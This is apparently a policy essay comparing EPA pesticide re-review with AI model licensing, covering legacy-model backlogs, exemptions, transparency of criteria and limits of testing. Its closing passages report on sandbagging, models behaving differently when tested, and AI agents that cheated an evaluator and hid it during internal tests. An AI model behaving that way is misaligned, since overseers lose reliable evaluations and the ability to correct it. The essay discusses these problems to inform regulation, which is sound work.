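EPA left older pesticides on sale while it spent decades re-examining them, which prevented shortages but gave existing companies an advantage over newcomers. The EU made a similar allowance for AI but set a deadline. According to the European Commission, companies with general-purpose models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Models last 10 to 15 months, so many will be gone before the deadline.

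Reviewing every existing model would swamp a new agency. In the invented queue, the agency can finish 46 reviews a year and needs 30 for new models, which leaves 16. If each of the 15 companies had four models in use when the law took effect, the 60 old models would take almost four years to clear, and most would be obsolete by then. If each company had to submit only its most capable model, the agency could finish in about 11 months. While the agency reviewed old models, new ones would wait much longer, because the old ones would use up all the spare capacity that keeps the queue short. Hiring temporary staff for the first year would be better.

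Limiting review to the strongest models would leave older ones on sale without it. An exemption process could cover them. Weil and colleagues suggest relieving a model of some requirements if it has fallen out of use, or if after months on the market it has not materially contributed to a particular risk. Meeting the second condition is weaker evidence of safety from rare disasters than from common harms, since an event that might happen once in ten years is unlikely to occur within a few months anyway.

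The light route could help a startup whose new model has to wait for review while unreviewed rivals stay on sale. The startup could show that its model adds no risk beyond that of the models already available. As with pesticide copies, this protects competition but accepts whatever danger the older models pose.

### Published criteria and statistics

EPA publishes its record, so outsiders know how late its reviews run. There is no such record for the American reviews of AI models. In August, ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports stronger AI rules, wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." The publicly known cases are too few to show that this happens "regularly," but the secrecy makes the claim impossible to check.

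The government could keep the tests secret and still publish a good deal. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a company withhold information only for a stated reason and period, and would never let classification hide the existence of a decision. They also propose that AI companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long anyone takes to check it. A regulator could publish the corresponding numbers for each model it reviewed, measuring delays from the original deadline so that extensions could not hide them. It should also report how long its pending applications have been waiting.

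Published numbers can also mislead, because an agency could improve its average by clearing easy cases first, as EPA may have done with minor filings. The number of models blocked would be a poor measure of an agency's work. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, because a good challenge can make blocking a model unnecessary.

Outside experts could check the NSA's classified standards. The Federation of American Scientists recommends federally funded research centers for this work, such as those at MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The centers' government agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner. It concedes that another assessor would add time, though the centers already have secure buildings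 and technical staff.

Criteria can be too precise as well as too secret. A detailed rule tells an applicant what to do, but it goes out of date quickly when the technology is changing. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to keep models secure, and closely supervising how developers carry them out. Rules would become more detailed as safety practices matured. The drawback is that a company cannot be sure it has done enough to satisfy a broad principle. Supervision also takes more skilled staff than checking compliance with detailed rules. FAI likes the FRONTIER Act because it leaves technical standards out of the statute and gives outside experts responsibility for technical decisions. The regulator could then revise its published tests every few months without waiting for Congress.

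### How far pesticides resemble AI models

The small number of applicants is the best reason to think AI review could be faster than EPA's. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may depend partly on an industry having few firms. A large training run also uses so many chips that the company renting them out can notice it, which would make unlicensed work easier to detect. But the number of companies able to build such models may grow, because better algorithms lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability.

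AI's rapid change would make it harder to review than pesticides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts abilities that improve from month to month with laws that take years to write. EPA could rely on the same kind of rat study for decades, and a company could plan a ten-year project around it. A test for AI may be too easy within a year, so a licensing agency would have to keep replacing its tests while handling applications.

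AI tests are also less reliable than most pesticide tests. Unlike a chemical, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. Evaluators following the European Commission's code are supposed to guard against one form of this, "sandbagging," in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Carpenter and Ezell add that the test questions may have appeared in the model's training data, so a high score could reflect memory rather than skill.

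AI agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it during OpenAI's internal tests between May and July 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The testers knew the system better than any government reviewer would, and they had more than the 30 days the executive order allows.

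Testers may also not know what to look for. *Certified Safe* discusses abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, such as solving difficult mathematics problems. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a clean toxicity study, and the regulator would have to rely more on monitoring and on its power to order new tests.

That power is weakest for models with published weights, because no order can bring back copies people have already downloaded. For these models, nearly all the protection has to come from review before release, which depends on tests that can miss important risks.
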